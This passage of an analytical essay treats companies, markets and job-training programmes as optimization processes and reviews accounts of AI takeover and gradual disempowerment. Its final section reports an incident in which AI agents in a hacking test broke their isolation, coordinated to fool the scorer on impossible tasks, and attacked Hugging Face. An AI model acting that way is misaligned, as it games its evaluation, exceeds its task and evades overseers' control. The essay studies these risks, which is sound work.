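The poster answered that an organization needs only the skills its goals require, and that many organizations already own warehouses full of computers. The disagreement mostly disappears once we specify the harm. An oil company can pollute a coast without being able to write a novel. But an optimizer trying to defeat all opposition couldn't know in advance which skills it would need, so Muehlhauser was right to ask for versatility in that case. A commenter objected that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow, and the reply was "Yet they rule the world anyway".

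### When a group has no ordering

A deeper objection is that a group may have no preference ordering, even if every member has a perfectly sensible one. Suppose three directors must choose a site for a factory from A, B and C:

- Anna prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Carla prefers C to A and A to B.

If the board votes on the sites two at a time, Anna and Carla put A above B, Anna and Ben put B above C, and Ben and Carla put C above A. The majority's preferences are circular, so no site is best.

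The formula for optimization power then gives no definite answer. Suppose the board builds at A. Going by the direct votes, two of the three sites, A and C, rank at least as high as A, which gives a score of 0.58 bits. But B beats C and C beats A, so if we follow the chain, B counts too and the score is zero. B and C would get the same scores as A under either method. Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about gene variants that beat one another in a circle also applies here.

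Someone could also exploit such a board. If the company already owned site A, a majority would vote to pay to exchange it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. If each exchange cost $1 million and each majority thought its preferred site was worth the fee, the company would spend $3 million to end up where it started.

Boards rarely behave like this, partly because the chair usually controls the agenda. If the board votes between A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. A chair who knows how the directors will vote can therefore get any of the three sites. An observer of many such meetings would find that the company does have a preference ordering, which matches the chair's.

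Cycles are also fairly uncommon with so few people and options. Three directors can each rank three sites in six ways, which gives 216 combinations, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If all the combinations were equally likely, a cycle would occur one time in 18. Real directors usually agree more than randomly chosen rankings would, because they all care about profit. There is no cycle if the options lie along a line, such as a small, medium or large budget, and each director likes an option less the further it is from his or her favourite in either direction.

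A cycle may spoil only part of the ordering. Suppose the board could also have chosen any of 1,000 worthless sites, which all three directors rank below A, B and C. If we treat the three good sites as tied, 3 of the 1,003 sites are at least as good as the one chosen, which gives a score of about 8.4 bits. Choosing a single best site would have scored about 10. The directors' disagreement makes the company's goal about 1.6 bits less precise, but the company is still very good at avoiding worthless sites.

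Arbital makes a similar concession about coherence. It grants that companies don't meet the conditions of theorems that derive a utility function from consistent choices, but says that the people in them don't either. Incoherence therefore can't exclude companies from a category that includes human beings. It does weaken predictions that rely on a utility function, such as the prediction that an AI will go to any lengths to protect its goals. Arbital observes that companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were too lazy to try.

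### When a group is an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), count a group as an agent if it forms beliefs about the world, has goals, and acts on its beliefs to reach its goals. Voting can make a group's beliefs inconsistent, just as it can its preferences. Suppose the three directors agree to launch a new drug only if it is both safe and likely to sell:

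| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give all members equal weight, treat all questions alike, and still always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

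A group that wants to act consistently must therefore give up one of these conditions. The board could vote only on safety and sales and let the decision follow from the answers. It would then launch the drug, although two of the three directors think it should not. The decision comes entirely from the directors' votes, but anyone who had polled them on whether to launch would have predicted the opposite. The company holds a view that most of its directors reject, which is a firmer basis for saying that it has goals of its own than the story about Joe and Apple.

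Many companies routinely do something like this. They keep minutes, check new decisions against old ones and hold managers to a written plan. Such a company can also protect and conceal its goals, as the institute expected an AI agent to do. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the dangers of smoking for decades while their own scientists were finding evidence of those dangers.

Buyers and sellers in a market have no procedure for deciding together what prices should achieve, or for checking that those decisions are consistent. By List and Pettit's standard, a market is therefore not an agent, though it may still be an optimization process, as natural selection is.

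### Do capable agents combine into one?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth went further and argued that groups of agents do not generally behave like a single agent. His main example was the market. He defended the claim in a public debate with Yudkowsky and continued the discussion the next morning with Nate Soares, who later became Yudkowsky's co-author. Soares wrote up the exchange in his own words, and Wentworth said the write-up didn't misrepresent his views in any important way.

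Wentworth distinguished two kinds of efficiency. A system is weakly efficient if nobody can drain its resources through a series of trades, as happened to the board that paid $3 million to end up where it started. It is strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a trader refuses to give one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to give one pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can drain this trader's resources, but accepting both trades would have left the trader one mushroom better off. A system must be strongly efficient before we can describe it with a utility function. Soares agreed, and admitted that he had sometimes blurred the two kinds.

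Wentworth thought competition explains why most systems that control valuable things are weakly efficient, since systems that aren't soon lose what they have to others. He saw no equally strong pressure toward strong efficiency, and he thought markets are not strongly efficient.

Suppose Alice's satisfaction is the number of peppers she has squared times the number of mushrooms, while Bob's is the number of peppers he has times the number of mushrooms squared. In one version of the market, Alice owns 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms and Bob has almost nothing. In the other, Bob owns 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms and Alice has almost nothing. A mushroom costs three peppers in both versions, because at that price neither Alice in the first nor Bob in the second wants to trade any further.

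An outsider offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms. The trade would raise Alice's satisfaction from 288,000 to 324,000, so she accepts. It would lower Bob's from 12,000 to 9,000, so he refuses. The two markets have the same prices but respond to the offer in opposite ways, depending on who is rich. A market's choices can therefore change as wealth moves between traders, even if their preferences stay the same.

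Soares replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. A market might have no consistent preferences about the total number of peppers and mushrooms but still have them about who owns what. It can coherently treat a gain for Alice differently from a gain for Bob.

Wentworth then offered an example that allows for this. In one trade, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In another, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. In an ordinary market neither trade happens, because Alice won't agree to the first and Bob won't agree to the second. The market therefore passes up a certain gain, since the two trades together would give Alice two more peppers and leave Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

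Soares thought that intelligent traders would find a way to take the available gain. Alice and Bob could accept both trades, and then Alice could give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper ahead. Wentworth noted that this works only if they can make side payments. Soares answered that people who want the resources will fight to establish channels for such payments, and that sufficiently good reasoners could manage without them. For example, if a coin toss decides whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse, and both agree beforehand to accept the result, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

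The agreement could fail because whoever loses the toss is better off refusing to pay the dollar. Soares was considering agents whose decision theory lets them keep such bargains when each knows that the other will. He also accepted that nobody can combine several agents into one from their utility functions alone. Utilities have no common unit, so the agents need some shared idea of a fair division. He hoped that standard solutions exist, such as settling halfway between each side's best and worst deals, and he didn't think that needing a shared idea of fairness was a large extra requirement.

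Wentworth said part of this changed his views, but he kept his claim about the world as it is. He argued that the pancreas and the thalamus will never negotiate side payments for the body's energy supply, and that even the best financial markets consist of people who coordinate badly. He suspected that individual traders are better described as small markets than as agents, because each has competing wishes. Soares agreed that many existing optimizers are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding losses. But he didn't think this mattered much for AI, and said it was "no coincidence" that AI, unlike the pancreas, threatens humanity's survival.

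The two positions are compatible if we distinguish existing groups from ideal ones. Wentworth was right that a market needs no overall goal to work and most of the markets we know don't have one. Soares's argument implies that they lack one because of the traders' limited abilities, not because they are groups. If the traders became better at making and keeping agreements, they would miss fewer gains, and the market would act more like a single agent. His argument shows that they would have a reason to move in that direction, but not that they would get all the way there, because agents who agree that a bargain would benefit everyone can still fight over how to divide the gains.

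Companies lie between the two. If Alice and Bob ran two divisions of the same company, they wouldn't need to trust each other or invent a side payment. Their manager could order both trades and move a pepper from one division's budget to the other's. But the manager needs accurate information to do this well, and Alice and Bob each have a reason to exaggerate what a pepper is worth, because they want large budgets.

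## What would follow from applying the concept to an institution?

Anyone applying the concept to a company or a public agency would look for the rule that determines which products, projects and people the institution keeps, and then try to change it. The personal goals of the people inside would matter less than this rule. The institute's early texts never carried out such an analysis, but the formula for optimization power is enough to start one.

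### A company's choice in bits

Suppose a food company has 1,024 designs for a new breakfast cereal and launches one of them. The chosen cereal ranks 4th by profit and 600th by its effect on public health. If all designs have equal weight, the share that does at least as well on profit is 4/1,024, or one in 256, so the choice scores 8 bits. For health, the share is 600/1,024, which gives about 0.8 bits.

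Measured by profit, the company did far better than a blind guess, which averages about 1.4 bits. Measured by health, it did slightly worse than a blind guess. The scores differ because the same cereal ranks differently under the two orderings.

Nobody in the company needs to want the most profitable cereal. Four employees could look at the designs in turn, each keeping a quarter of those that reach them. A food scientist keeps the recipes a tasting panel likes best, a buyer keeps those with the cheapest ingredients, an engineer keeps those that suit the existing machines, and a sales manager keeps those that supermarkets are keenest to stock. If these qualities make a cereal profitable, the four designs left will be the four most profitable. The company can then choose among them at random and still score at least 8 bits, 2 from each employee. The employees might all prefer that people ate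 a healthier breakfast, and none of them needs to have seen a profit forecast.

As with the wheat, the score would be the same whether somebody designed these four tests to maximize profit or the company arrived at them over the years by dropping habits that preceded failed launches.

One cereal is weak evidence of how the company treats health, since a design chosen at random would rank 600th or worse about 40% of the time. A long series of launches would be stronger evidence. If the company ignores health, its cereals will average about 1.4 bits on the health ranking. If the cheap and tasty ingredients are also the unhealthy ones, its cereals will cluster near the bottom of that ranking. In the extreme case, where the health ranking is the exact reverse of the profit ranking, the 4th most profitable design ranks 1,021st for health and scores 0.004 bits.

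### Job centres and their targets

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) set up what was for years the largest federal training programme in the United States. The programme began in 1982 and worked through more than 600 local centres, which offered poor people classroom training, subsidized jobs at private firms and help finding work. It was meant to raise participants' earnings and employment over the following years by improving their skills. However, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that the government judged the centres by how many participants had jobs when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and by how much the employed ones were paid. A successful centre could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget.

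These figures leave out what the participants would have earned without any training. A centre can do well on them by accepting people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. Good training can even lower the figures, because someone who goes on to further study earns less at first.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, tested the official measures with data from a randomized experiment at 16 of the centres. A lottery decided which accepted applicants could use the programme and which were excluded for 18 months. Surveys about 18 and 30 months later recorded earnings and employment, and the difference between those with access and those without gives the programme's average effect. The researchers divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups, by traits such as age, education, welfare receipt and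 time since their last job, and estimated the effect for each group. They then checked whether the groups that looked best on the official measures gained most.

The official measures were mostly poor predictors of gains. The researchers made 32 comparisons, using four official measures and four kinds of gain for women and men separately. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains between groups, and half of the comparisons came out below 2%. In 15 of the 16 comparisons for women, better scores went with smaller gains. For example, an extra dollar of hourly pay on leaving the programme went with an 18-month earnings gain about $578 smaller. The measures based on employment did better for men, with a positive relationship in seven of eight cases.

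The strongest of the 32 relationships linked higher hourly pay among women to smaller gains in employment. Suppose a centre recruited only from the group with the highest pay of the 43, a choice that scores 5.4 bits when measured by pay. If pay and gains in employment both follow a bell curve, that group would typically rank about 34th for gains, which scores about a third of a bit.

This evidence is weaker than the count of wrong signs suggests. Only one of the 15 negative relationships for women was statistically significant at the 5% level, and all 16 comparisons drew on the same women. The estimated gains were also imprecise for most groups, which would make even a good measure look like a poor predictor. The 16 centres had volunteered. However, Heckman and colleagues found six other studies of the same question. Four reached very similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most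 favourable one covered a programme that gave similar people the same training for a single occupation, home care.

The 2002 article also found evidence that the centres responded to the standards. It is less clear how much this harmed the trainees, though cream skimming seems to have done them little harm. If training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, women from the 20th to the 90th percentile all gained roughly $800 over 18 months, so it hardly mattered which of them a centre accepted. Caseworkers also heard little about how people fared in the long run, and other research found that they couldn't predict who would benefit. Even without the standards, their choices might have been almost random with respect to gains. The programme therefore looks more like a cereal company that ignores health than one that works against it. The experiment also couldn't show whether the standards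 made staff work harder, which might have helped everyone.

Centres could not pay the award to their staff as bonuses. But Heckman and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that even a centre concerned only with its trainees' lifetime gains may pursue the target, because a bigger budget next year will let it help more people.

Suppose a centre can produce gains of $10 million a year by choosing the trainees who will benefit most. If it chooses trainees who will help it meet the target, it produces only $9 million this year but has an even chance of a 25% larger budget next year, which would produce another $2.5 million. Its expected gains over two years are $20.25 million if it pursues the target and $20 million if it ignores it, so it should pursue the target. If the government had shared the same award money equally among the centres, each could have produced $21.25 million. The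 contest therefore costs each centre's trainees $1 million, even though every centre wants only to help them.

### Changing the rule

To understand such a centre, an analyst would examine what the system keeps and discards: which managers are promoted, which projects get money, which companies go bankrupt and which politicians win enough votes. Interviewing the staff about their values would help little. The selection rule in the cereal company consists of the four employees' tests, and in the training programme it was the formula for the award.

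The cereal company has no goal system to edit, unlike the machine the institute planned to build. Even if a new chief executive cared about health and made speeches about it, the company would keep making the same cereal unless the tests changed.

Suppose a law adds a test that bars the less healthy half of the designs. If health and profit are unrelated, each design has an even chance of being allowed, so the most profitable one still allowed ranks, on average, 2nd by profit among all the designs, and the company loses almost nothing. If the two rankings are exact opposites, the best design still allowed ranks 513th, and the company has a strong reason to fight the law or find a way around it. Whether the company neglects health or works against it therefore affects which remedy is likely to last.

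Liability changes how products rank by profit. Suppose a sugary cereal would earn $10 million and cause $6 million in medical costs, while a plainer one would earn $8 million and cause $1 million. If the company has to pay the medical costs, it makes $4 million from the sugary cereal and $7 million from the plainer one. Its accountants will favour the healthier product even if they don't care about anyone's health. Disclosure works through the buyers. Printing the sugar content on the front of the box changes what supermarkets want to stock, provided that shoppers read it and care.

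All these remedies depend on someone measuring the harm or the benefit, which was the difficulty with the training programme. The government used short-run figures because they were cheap and arrived in time for managers to use. Measuring real gains takes years and a comparison group. In the experiment, measures taken 13 weeks after people left the programme usually predicted those gains less well than measures taken on the day they left. The programme that replaced JTPA nevertheless included a measure of whether people were still employed six months after finding work.

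People can correct an institution's mistakes, but Yudkowsky expected them to get no second attempt with a self-improving AI. A government, for example, can run a bad award formula for years, learn from economists that it rewards the wrong thing, and replace it.

The same approach would treat an AI developer as an optimizer and analyse it along with its product. In the institute's account, the developer matters mainly because it may fail to give the machine the goals it intended. But the developer also selects which version of the machine to release. For example, a developer might train 1,024 versions of a system, half of them dangerous, and use a safety test that catches 99% of the dangerous ones. About five dangerous versions would pass, along with the 512 safe ones, so a version chosen at random from those that passed would have about a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if the dangerous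 versions are the most profitable, and the developer releases the most profitable version that passed, it will release one of the five.

The test results would not reveal this, because the released version passed. The warning sign is how the company chose that version. An independent test of equal quality, applied only to the winning version, would catch it 99 times out of 100. But if the company responds to each failure by submitting the next most profitable version, the chance that one of the five passes rises to about 5%. The institute's 2010 warning that an AI arms race might favour the least cautious competitor came close to this kind of analysis, since it concerns what a race selects for, whatever the competitors want.

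### How much does the number add?

Because the analyst chooses the ordering, it is easy to accuse a company of optimizing for something. Suppose the company picks one of 1,024 cereals at random, and a critic checks the choice against 256 unrelated orderings, such as by colour, crunchiness or the grain farmers' income. The chance that at least one ordering puts the cereal in its top four is about 63%. If that ordering is crunchiness, the critic could claim that the company exerted 8 bits of optimization in favour of crunchiness, even though the choice was random.

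*Measuring Optimization Power* requires an attributed preference to improve predictions, which is a partial safeguard. For the company, this means choosing a ranking based on the early launches and testing it on later ones. A ranking that fits one random cereal by luck has a 1 in 256 chance of fitting the next.

The baseline matters here, as it did for the wheat. If it left out the designs that supermarkets would refuse to stock, the sales manager's 2 bits would disappear. In a real company, nobody could list the designs it never considered, let alone rank them. Yudkowsky accepted that exact optimization powers can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the measure as an ideal to compare rougher methods with.

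Economists may not have needed the concept of optimization power, because principal-agent theory already covers the training programme. That theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests or knows more. The government could not observe the gains it wanted, so it paid for something it could observe, and the centres attended to that. Heckman and colleagues put their result in these terms, writing that the measures "do not solve the principal-agent problem". They did not use bits, and their regressions contain more information than a score based on ranks would, because they show how many dollars of gain went with each dollar of pay. Principal-agent theory can also be used to predict how an agent will respond to a new contract, which the formula for optimization power does not predict.

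The formula's contribution is that it doesn't need a principal. Nobody delegated anything to the bankruptcies that determine which cereal companies survive, but an observer can still ask which kinds of company tend to survive and how strong that tendency is. The observer can also score a decision by an ordering that neither party to a contract holds, such as one based on public health. Economists have long studied the costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders, which they call "externalities", so they would gain little from the formula, perhaps only a common scale and the habit of comparing outcomes with chance. The institute had more to gain, because it could have used its own vocabulary to compare companies with the machines it feared.

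### Yudkowsky's later account of institutions

When Yudkowsky wrote at length about failing institutions, he used economics instead. His short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which MIRI published in 2017, opens with a chapter called *Inadequacy and Modesty*, which asks when people should think they can do something unusually well. His answer depends on how good the surrounding institutions are, and he explains bad ones mainly through Nash equilibria, situations in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A society can be stuck in one even though another equilibrium would suit everyone better.

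His main example is the intravenous food that American hospitals gave to babies who could not digest normally. For decades its fat came from soybean oil. He quotes the results of a clinical trial from a popular book. Of 49 babies who already had liver damage and received soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant. Of 42 who received fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. Nobody wanted the babies to die, but a doctor who used an unapproved formula could lose their job, a hospital that kept such a doctor could face a lawsuit, and a scientist who ran a large confirming trial would get little credit for it.

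Yudkowsky's simplified model of academic research comes closest to the analysis of the cereal company. In the model, researchers want citations and their funders want prestige, so any project that offers enough of both gets done. A project that would save many lives but offers neither is not done, and a single altruist cannot rescue it, because an altruistic researcher would find no funder and an altruistic funder would find no researcher. The chosen projects would rank high on citations and prestige but might do no better than chance on lives saved. Yudkowsky did not put it that way. In his account, the people pursue goals and the system only determines where their efforts balance. He also reported that AI researchers often told him they worried about safety but did not dare to say so openly. This applies the analysis to what researchers say, not to which systems their employers choose to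 build.

Another of his examples shows why the choice of description matters. Suppose the conventional wisdom among investors is that the best entrepreneurs have red hair. A new company needs several rounds of funding, so early investors may all consider the belief silly and still refuse to back a blonde founder, because they expect later investors to refuse. If one founder in 64 has red hair and only those founders get money, the system supplies 6 bits of selection for red hair per founder, even if no investor cares about hair.

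By the institute's own definition, this could count as an optimization process with a preference that nobody holds. The book treats it as a sticky equilibrium of beliefs. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who personified such failures as the demon Moloch and found the image useful because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

The two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when somebody interferes. If all the investors learned on the same day that none of them cared about hair, the preference for red hair would disappear and not return. But if a law banned sugar, the cereal company's buyer and food scientist would look for the next cheap ingredient that the tasting panel liked, and profit would recover at least in part. One coordinated change is therefore enough for a system that is only stuck, while a system that keeps steering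 toward the same target needs a change in whatever rewards it for getting there, and probably further changes once it has adapted.

Yudkowsky also discusses this kind of adaptation in his book. In one dialogue, a character objects that if hospitals rewarded doctors for high survival rates, the doctors would turn away the sickest patients. A visitor from a better-run world replies that a specialist should estimate each patient's chances and be judged on the accuracy of those estimates, while surgeons should be judged on how their patients do relative to the estimates. The training programme had a version of this remedy, since states could adjust each centre's targets for the local economy and the kind of people it served. Heckman and colleagues compared the groups on unadjusted figures, so their results don't show how much the adjustment helped.

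## How well do later accounts of danger from many optimizers work?

Later accounts explain well how competition could hand most decisions to machines without anyone choosing that result. They are less convincing about the final step, in which everyone loses power, including the people who own the machines. That step requires either AIs that don't do what their owners want or owners who can't stop competing. A hacking incident in July 2026 showed that many AI agents can pursue one goal together without anyone organizing them as a group.

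### Companies without people

In 2014, Scott Alexander used the demon Moloch to represent competition that makes everyone give up what they value in order to keep up. His *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considered where such competition might lead once machines could run companies.

He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers have families to support, and the chief executive wants a yacht. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company could raise its profits by replacing the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. An automated fund might then buy the company, and its customers might become automated trucks that carry raw materials. If every company did this, the economy could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

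Alexander saw a problem with his story. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next could sell only to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a human, as should every chain of shareholders. He thought this could fail by accident. A company that makes mining robots from steel and a company that uses those robots to produce steel might go on supplying each other forever. Errors might also build up along a chain of a hundred companies if each slightly misjudges what the next one wants. If each company preserved 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would be left at the end. But real customers complain and switch suppliers, so errors in a supply chain seldom multiply unchecked.

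He didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory first. But he noticed that automated companies would turn a political problem into a technical one. Unlike the cereal company, an automated company would have a goal system that could be edited. It would have only the scruples that somebody had programmed into it, so controlling it would mean solving the problem of Friendly AI.

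In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two routes to disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes both. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. The job centres' caseworkers were poor at predicting who would benefit, but a program that could predict the official figures accurately would optimize for them much more strongly, so any conflict between the figures and the real aim would do more damage. In the second, training, like competition between companies or species, can favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. Such patterns may come to dominate a system and then break it suddenly.

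Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, looked for the cause in competition itself. He defined a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

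Critch's main example is the "production web":

1. Software companies sell programs that can do most of a manager's work.
2. Companies that don't use the programs fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. Automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster, until together they can make everything they need.
4. Boards and regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and the flood of cheap goods makes it hard to prove harm in court.
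5. People realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but they now depend on the companies too much to stop them.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch told the story in three ways. In the first, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in the second they do the reverse. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. All three end the same way because competitive pressure removes slow producers, including people, by whatever route is available. As with Deep Blue's chess games, an observer could predict the result without knowing the moves, but Critch declined to treat such a process as an agent. He also counted *Inadequate Equilibria* among the earlier successes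 of this way of thinking.

Three stories by one writer can illustrate the concept, but they aren't enough to establish that the process is as robust as he believes. The extinction step is especially hard to defend. Competition may force a company to automate, but it doesn't force the company to use its profits against its shareholders' wishes. A company whose AI did what the shareholders wanted could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly and then pay them the proceeds.

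Shared costs are a partial answer. Suppose 1,000 companies can each earn $10 million from a process that does $15 million of damage to air and water, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000. Each company's owners gain $10 million and bear only $15,000 of the damage their company causes, so every company goes ahead. Together, the companies do $15 million of damage to each company's owners, who end up $5 million worse off. AIs that served their own company's owners perfectly would produce this result. They could also help the owners agree on a limit, so the loss isn't inevitable. Critch wanted work both on giving AIs strong preferences against human extinction and on making competition less intense.

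### Why do institutions serve people?

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than the deliberate steering but is hard to notice, because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI removes the need, they expect all three systems to drift away from what people want, even if each AI follows its instructions.

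In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People can buy things mainly because they can sell their work. A market ranks outcomes by what buyers will pay, as in the auction for concert tickets, so the preferences of people with no income would not count. Companies would have little choice but to replace their workers, since those that insisted on close human oversight would lose to faster rivals. Workers would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so employers would need AI sooner.

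Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not prove them wrong, but this also makes their theory hard to test until late. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people live well but no longer direct the economy, from a harsher one, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

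States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which has given even dictators a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. Obedient machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers can, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This evidence isn't decisive, because Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income. However, Norway also still taxes its people and relies on their work.

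Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a culture that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AIs could keep such a culture going. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes turned into a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which then entered the training data of later models, and people found that models from other companies could easily imitate the character. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines could reproduce it.

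Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems can spread through the connections between the three systems, even though readers might expect the systems to correct one another, as when a state regulates a market. If a government replaced lost wages with payments funded by AI companies, people would come to depend on the state as it stopped needing them. Limits on AI would also be expensive, so companies would try to evade them, and countries that imposed them might fall behind. The paper's proposals include measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenues and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. But Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome.

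### Who would lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed criticism, accepts that most people could lose their influence this way but doubts that everyone would. People own the capital, so if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies might keep their pay low, and governments could tax it.

Suppose an economy of 100 people produces $10 million a year. Each person earns a wage of $60,000, and the remaining $4 million is profit for the ten owners among them. AI then replaces all the workers and makes the economy ten times as large. The ten owners now receive all $100 million and the other ninety people receive nothing, but the AIs have gained no power. A 10% tax would give the ninety about $111,000 each, nearly twice their old wage.

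However, the outcome now depends entirely on that tax. Someone who loses their savings will probably recover if they can still work, but someone with no work, no savings and nothing the state needs must rely on the goodwill of the owners and the government. Owning capital at the start may not be enough protection either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

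The criticism about culture is similar. AIs may produce most of it, but people with money will decide what to consume. People whom AI manipulates will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. This assumes that consumers' tastes are their own. Culture also shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, so whoever produces most of it will influence demand.

The claim that the owners would lose power too is harder to defend. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the leading countries. If their AIs were truthful and obedient, these people would get plenty of warning and have strong reasons to agree on limits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that everyone losing power to obedient AIs is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people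 want. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound as long as those few dozen people can agree on how to divide the gains.

Formal control may also mean less than it seems to. The British monarchy supports the idea that a title can outlast the power behind it. The government collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how it spends them. If AIs served a company or a ministry rather than the person at its head, that person could end up in the king's position. But the example doesn't support the idea that powerful people will give way quietly, because Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, lost, and was executed in 1649.

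The critic also constructs a better version of the argument, and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 companies in several rival regions sell AIs. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, and gradually come to accept AIs that spend some resources on their own projects. People who object deploy fewer AIs, so their share of the economy shrinks. These AIs don't seek power, but they don't fully serve people's interests. The critic doubts that this middle state would last, because millions of fast AIs would be working on alignment in the meantime. They would probably either solve the problem or be so badly misaligned that the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

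Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objected that humans were never in control and that the paper gives no real argument that AIs would collude against them. Neither objection fully answers Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends only on the claim that institutions have had reasons to look after people, and who state that no coordinated grab for power is necessary. The post's stronger objection is that society rarely turns on anyone except serious criminals, even though a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against everyone else. Many countries also support pensioners, whose work nobody needs. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, and an AI would not have that reason to support people.

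Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People act on what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour leads them to empty a sound bank. The fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause organized resistance or open conflict before AI could take control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an automated security force might predict unrest and shut it down, but that applies only late in the process. Until then, states would need taxpayers and soldiers, so Jedlička is right that a realistic account should include conflict.

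### The single-optimizer case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for the older, single-machine view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They said that companies can't choose what a superintelligence will want, because they train AIs and don't write their goals line by line. In their view, it would almost certainly want something for which human beings were useless or in the way, and nobody could stop it. One of the book's three parts tells the story of a single AI called Sable. Critics have said the book relies on parables where it needs evidence. The production web is also a story, so it is open to the same criticism.

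Having several superintelligences wouldn't protect people much if Soares is right that capable agents find ways to take any available gain. The AIs could divide the world's resources among themselves, and people would have little to offer in the negotiations. Alexander's story might end the same way, since he expected automated companies to become superintelligent AIs eventually. The two kinds of account are therefore compatible, because competition can explain why companies build dangerous AIs and the AIs' goals can explain why the result is fatal.

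The accounts differ over what would prevent a disaster. If every AI did what its owner wanted, the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would not happen. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues argue that even then, competition could push most people aside. Much of the argument about gradual disempowerment concerns this case, which nobody has been able to test.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

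In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI provided some evidence about groups of AIs that exceed their instructions. The company was running a test of hacking ability on tens of thousands of AI agents, each a single run of a model with its own task and a limited budget. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

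Nobody had given the agents a common goal, but many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. A general way to fool the scorer would help them all, so hundreds of agents looked for one. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

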